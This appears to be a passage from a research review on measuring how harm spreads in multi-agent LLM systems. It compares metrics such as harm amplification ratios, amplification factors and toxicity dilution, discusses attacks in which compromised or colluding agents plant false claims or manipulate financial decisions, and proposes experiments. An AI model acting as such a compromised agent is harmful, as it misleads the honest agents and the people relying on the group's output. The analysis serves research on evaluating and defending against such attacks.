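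Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, came closest to varying the share of hostile agents. They simulated a forum of 30 agents with different personalities, using a model without the usual restrictions on abusive language. Replies to toxic messages tended to be toxic, with a correlation of 0.39. The researchers then simulated a forum of six agents, made up of the five most toxic and the least toxic. They ran it for five times as many rounds so that both forums had the same number of turns.

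The agents, including the one that had been least toxic, became more toxic in the small forum than they had been in the large one. If we count the five most toxic agents as hostile, their number stayed the same while their share rose from 17% to 83%. This is a fixed-number experiment in reverse, and the result fits the idea that civil agents dilute hostility. But there was only one run with one small group, and the 24 agents left out were not all civil. The experiment also cannot show whether the higher hostile share or the smaller group made the agents more toxic.

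Fidone and colleagues also compared ways of moderating the forum, replaying each simulation with and without moderation. A standard warning to agents that had posted something toxic made little difference on average. Warnings adapted to each agent's personality reduced total toxicity by about 8%. Banning agents after their second toxic message cut total toxicity by about half, but also removed 45% of all content, much of it harmless. The remaining messages were only about 13% less toxic on average than before.

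Mangold asks how large a team has to be to absorb one toxic member. The debates had only two agents each, so they could not test the effect of team size. In the epidemic model, the answer depends on whether each hostile message provokes more than one further hostile message on average.

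## How the choice of measure decides the result

A long conversation can contain more hostility in total than a short one but less per message. Researchers who add up the hostility may therefore report that it was amplified where those who average it report that it disappeared. Studies of false claims have the same problem, with even more measures to choose from.

### One run scored in several ways

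Suppose eleven agents discuss for six rounds whether a supplier's safety certificate is valid. The certificate has expired, but two compromised agents insist in every round that it is valid. Some of the nine honest agents come to agree, but most of those later change their minds. Each false message gets a severity score, from 0 for a heavily hedged mention to 1 for an unhedged assertion.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
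|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents giving the false answer (of 9) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| All agents giving the false answer (of 11) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Majority verdict | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Harmful messages so far | 3 | 8 | 15 | 21 | 26 | 30 |
| Severity of each honest agent's false message | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total severity from honest agents | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

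The group's final verdict suggests that it resisted the attack, but the attack would have succeeded if the group had stopped after round 3 or 4. The share of honest agents giving the false answer doubled from 11% to 22% between the first round and the last, which looks like amplification. Measured by total severity, however, the harmful behaviour seems to have faded, because their messages became mild enough to halve the total.

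Men and colleagues score their towns by the worst round, which here would give yet another result, with 56% of honest agents misled. The number of misled agents fell by 60% from that peak to the end. The running total of harmful messages cannot fall, and it would keep growing even if every honest agent recovered, because the two compromised agents never stop sending them.

The best measure depends on how the group's output is used. If somebody acts only on the final verdict, the brief false majority did no damage. If an agent can place an order during the discussion, the peak matters more. If customers read every message, the total also matters more.

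### Counting the compromised agents' own answers

In the example, the number of honest agents giving the false answer doubled, but the total rose by only a third, from three to four. The share of all agents giving it also cannot fall below 18%, because two of the eleven are compromised.

Counting compromised agents in the result can also create a trend with group size. Suppose 20% of the honest agents give the false answer at every size. With two compromised agents, the share of all agents giving the false answer is 52% in a group of five, 28% in a group of 20 and 22% in a group of 100. An experiment that fixes the number of compromised agents would therefore show toxicity disappearance even though honest agents were no harder to mislead in larger groups. If the share of compromised agents is fixed instead, counting them raises the result equally at every size and creates no trend.

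### Why one compromised agent can outscore several

To calculate harm amplification in their financial system, Rahman and colleagues ran each query twice from the same starting data, once with an attack and once without. They then scored how far each agent's behaviour differed between the two runs, for example in its figures, its wording or its decision to approve a transfer. The score is the average of one rule-based rating and two ratings by AI judges. If L is the sum of the targeted agents' scores and S is the sum of the other agents' scores, harm amplification is

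HA = (L + S) / L = 1 + S/L.

This formula gives a ratio of 1 when no harm reaches the other agents, and the ratio cannot fall below that. It therefore cannot show that a group reduced the harm it started with. The table gives average results when no defence is used.

| | One compromised specialist | Colluding specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in targeted agents | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Harm in the other agents | 0.65 | 0.35 |
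| Harm in all agents | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Harm amplification | 3.91 | 1.47 |
| Attack success rate | 58% | 69% |
| Damage to the run as a whole (0 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The colluding agents succeeded more often and did more damage, but their ratio was less than half as high. One reason is that the ratio divides total harm by the harm from the compromised agents themselves. If L rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while S stays at 0.6, total harm rises from 0.8 to 1.2, but the ratio falls from 4 to 2. The colluding agents also had fewer others to affect. When three of seven specialists are attacked, at most four others can pick up the harm, compared with six when one is attacked.

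A defence can lower the ratio without reducing total harm. In one test, a compromised analyst inflated a share price. A defence that checks each agent's output against the record of its work lowered the ratio from 3.44 to 1.52, but total harm stayed at 0.55. The ratio fell because the analyst's own score rose from 0.16 to 0.36, perhaps because the scoring treats a blocked answer as a departure from the clean run. The defence still helped, since the attack success rate fell from 44% to 6%. In another test, a delayed attack on two agents succeeded every time, but the ratio was 1 because the harm did not spread beyond those two.

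### Growth from the first round to the last

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, uses an amplification factor that compares two points in time:

AF = (sum of all agents' hallucination rates in the last round) / (the same sum in the first round).

An agent's hallucination rate is the share of its claims that are unsupported and incorrect. In the main experiments, six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max discussed 1,317 factual questions for five rounds.

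The two kinds of ratio can move in opposite directions. In the invented group, the number of agents giving the false answer rises from three to four, so a factor like Jamshidi's would be 1.33. A ratio like HARP's, with severity as the measure of harm, would rise from 1.4 in round 1 to 2.25 in round 3, then fall to 1.2 in round 6, below where it started.

A factor above 1 does not mean that the group did worse than a single agent. Without a defence, Jamshidi's groups had a factor of 1.34, but their average hallucination rate was 11.8%, compared with 13.1% for one agent. This comparison also depends on the choice of round, because the 11.8% appears to be an average over all five rounds. If the rate rose steadily, it would have started near 10% and ended near 13.5%, slightly above the single agent's rate.

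In a ring of agents, the factor of 1.18 suggests growth, but the estimated reproduction number of 0.86 suggests decline. Both can be true because a compromised agent keeps starting new chains of false claims. Jamshidi also calculated the reproduction number from modelled chances of adoption, not by counting who misled whom.

The number of rounds also affects the result. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) measured harm over ten rounds of reflection and found that it grew by about 2 to 3% per round in the strongest models. The study describes the harm as preserved, not strongly amplified, but over the nine steps from the first round to the tenth, this growth compounds to a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. Jamshidi's factor of 1.34 over four steps means faster growth, about 7.6% per step, but the two results are closer than the words "preserved" and "amplified" suggest.

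Jamshidi also found that the factor rose with group size, from 1.18 with three agents to 1.34 with six, 1.48 with nine and 1.61 with twelve. The paper does not give the number of compromised agents at each size. If that number stayed the same, the result contradicts toxicity disappearance. If it rose in proportion to group size, the result is amplification at a fixed share. The exact factors are also uncertain. When one compromised agent planted false claims, the published rates rose from 8.2% in the first round to 14.6% in the last, which is a factor of 1.78, but the paper reports 1.28.

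### Error amplification without any messages

An error amplification figure can be high even when agents don't influence each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, with no attackers and equal computing budgets. It reports two kinds of error amplification. The task-level factor is the team's error rate divided by a single agent's. The trace-level factor is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures cause.

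Agents that worked separately, without messaging each other, had the highest trace-level factor, 17.2. Their average success rate was 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for a single agent, so their task-level factor was only about 1.18. Teams that debated as equals had a trace-level factor of 7.8 but succeeded slightly more often than a single agent, at 47.7%. A reader who saw only the 7.8 would expect these teams to make many more errors.

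Failure rates can also multiply when agents never interact. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that work on separate parts of a task, where a single uncorrected error makes the whole task fail. If each agent independently makes such an error with probability p, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten agents and p = 2%, that is 18.3%, about nine times a single agent's failure rate. The ratio of the team's failure rate to a single agent's can approach n but never exceed it. The main teams in the study by Kim and colleagues had at most four agents, so the study's figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of this kind.

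### Other sources of false trends

Measuring how much harm an attack adds requires clean runs, in which there is no attack. If 20% of answers are false under attack and 15% are false without one, the attack added only five percentage points. The clean error rate may also change with group size, so each size needs its own clean runs. HARP pairs every attacked run with a clean one, but two clean runs of the same query would probably also differ in wording, so some of the harm it finds in untargeted agents may be ordinary variation.

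**Pass-or-fail cut-offs.** Like a majority verdict, a pass-or-fail score can jump when the underlying harm changes only slightly. In the simulated market of Zhang and colleagues, severity rose smoothly while the collapse rate jumped. Some systems have a cut-off built in. Rahman and colleagues note that a slightly lower risk score can flip a transfer from rejected to approved. For such a system, the pass-or-fail result is worth reporting alongside a gradual measure.

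**Automatic judges.** In Jamshidi, an automatic fact-checker agreed with human judgments on 92.7% of 1,000 claims. Errors at that level can still make growth look smaller than it is. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 4% of sound claims and misses 6% of false ones. If the true rate of false claims doubles from 5% to 10%, the measured rate rises from 8.5% to 13%, a factor of only 1.5. AI judges' scores can also be inconsistent. In two of HARP's results, a judge's score for all agents was lower than its score for the targeted agents alone, although the larger group includes the smaller one. Toxicity detectors can also fail to predict harm, as when summaries rated non-toxic still led to hostile replies.

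The number of compromised agents has to be a whole number, so a nominally fixed share varies with group size. Rounding 25% to whole agents gives one of five (20%), two of six (33%) and two of seven (29%). In large groups this hardly matters. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated their size trend with the actual shares, the exponent changed only from 0.222 to 0.224.

A study can test too few group sizes, as the fixed-share labelling experiment did, or have too few runs. If 6 of 12 runs fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 75%. For two of their task sets, Kim and colleagues had only 20 tasks per setting, so the margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way. Related results also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations but only six sets of tasks, and most of their significant findings stopped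 being significant once they allowed for this. Similarly, eleven agents that have talked to each other do not provide eleven independent observations.

**A changing mix of models.** In Jamshidi's tests, six GPT-5.3 agents had an amplification factor of 1.49, and six DeepSeek agents had 1.20. Changing the model had about as much effect as tripling the group from three agents to nine. In the simulated market, language models controlled up to 5 of 100 traders but only 10 of 2,000, so their share fell from as much as 5% to 0.5% as the group grew.

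### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary N and K together. Groups of 3, 9, 15, 27 and 99 agents work well because a third of each is a whole number (1, 3, 5, 9 and 33) and an odd number of votes cannot tie. Each size would also have runs with one compromised agent and with none. Adding groups with 3 of 27 and 11 of 99 compromised would give a second fixed share, since both are 11%, the same as 1 of 9. All groups would use the same model or the same proportions of several models.

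The researchers would then run each combination under four conditions:

- Agents exchange no messages but revise their own answers as many times as they would in a discussion.
- Honest agents read messages from compromised agents but not from each other.
- Every agent reads two others.
- Every agent reads all the others.

Scoring only the honest agents, let q be the share that gives the false answer. The effect of harmful messages is then

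(q with messages − q without messages, under attack) − (q with messages − q without messages, no attack).

The second bracket removes the effect that discussion has on errors even without an attacker. Researchers would also record the verdict, severity, peak and final state, and in some runs they would remove the compromised agents halfway through. Using the same tasks and random starting conditions throughout would make the comparisons more precise. They could get an interval for each measure by repeatedly resampling the tasks, keeping each task's results together. With about 100 runs per setting, the interval for a 50% failure rate would be roughly 40 to 60%.

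The table shows what each explanation predicts for the share of honest agents misled.

| Explanation | Fixed number, larger group | Fixed share, larger group | Distinguishing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote counting alone | No change | No change | Only the verdict changes with size, and messages make no difference |
| Limited contact with compromised agents | Falls | No change | Stopping honest agents from reading each other makes little difference |
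| Self-sustaining spread | Stays high once an outbreak takes hold, but the peak comes later | Stays high | Stopping honest agents from reading each other greatly reduces harm |
| Reach that grows with the group | Falls little, or rises | Rises | The rise disappears when every agent reads only two others |
| Conformity with a tipping share | Drops suddenly below the tipping share | No change, apart from chance in small groups | The group stays switched after the compromised agents leave |
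| Control of a key role | No change | No change | Moving the compromised agent to another role changes the result |
| Shared errors | No change | No change | Honest agents fail on the same tasks even without messages |

Several of these explanations can apply at once, so one may account for the verdict and another for the share of misled agents. For example, conformity could determine how many honest agents are misled, while vote counting determines how often that produces a wrong verdict.
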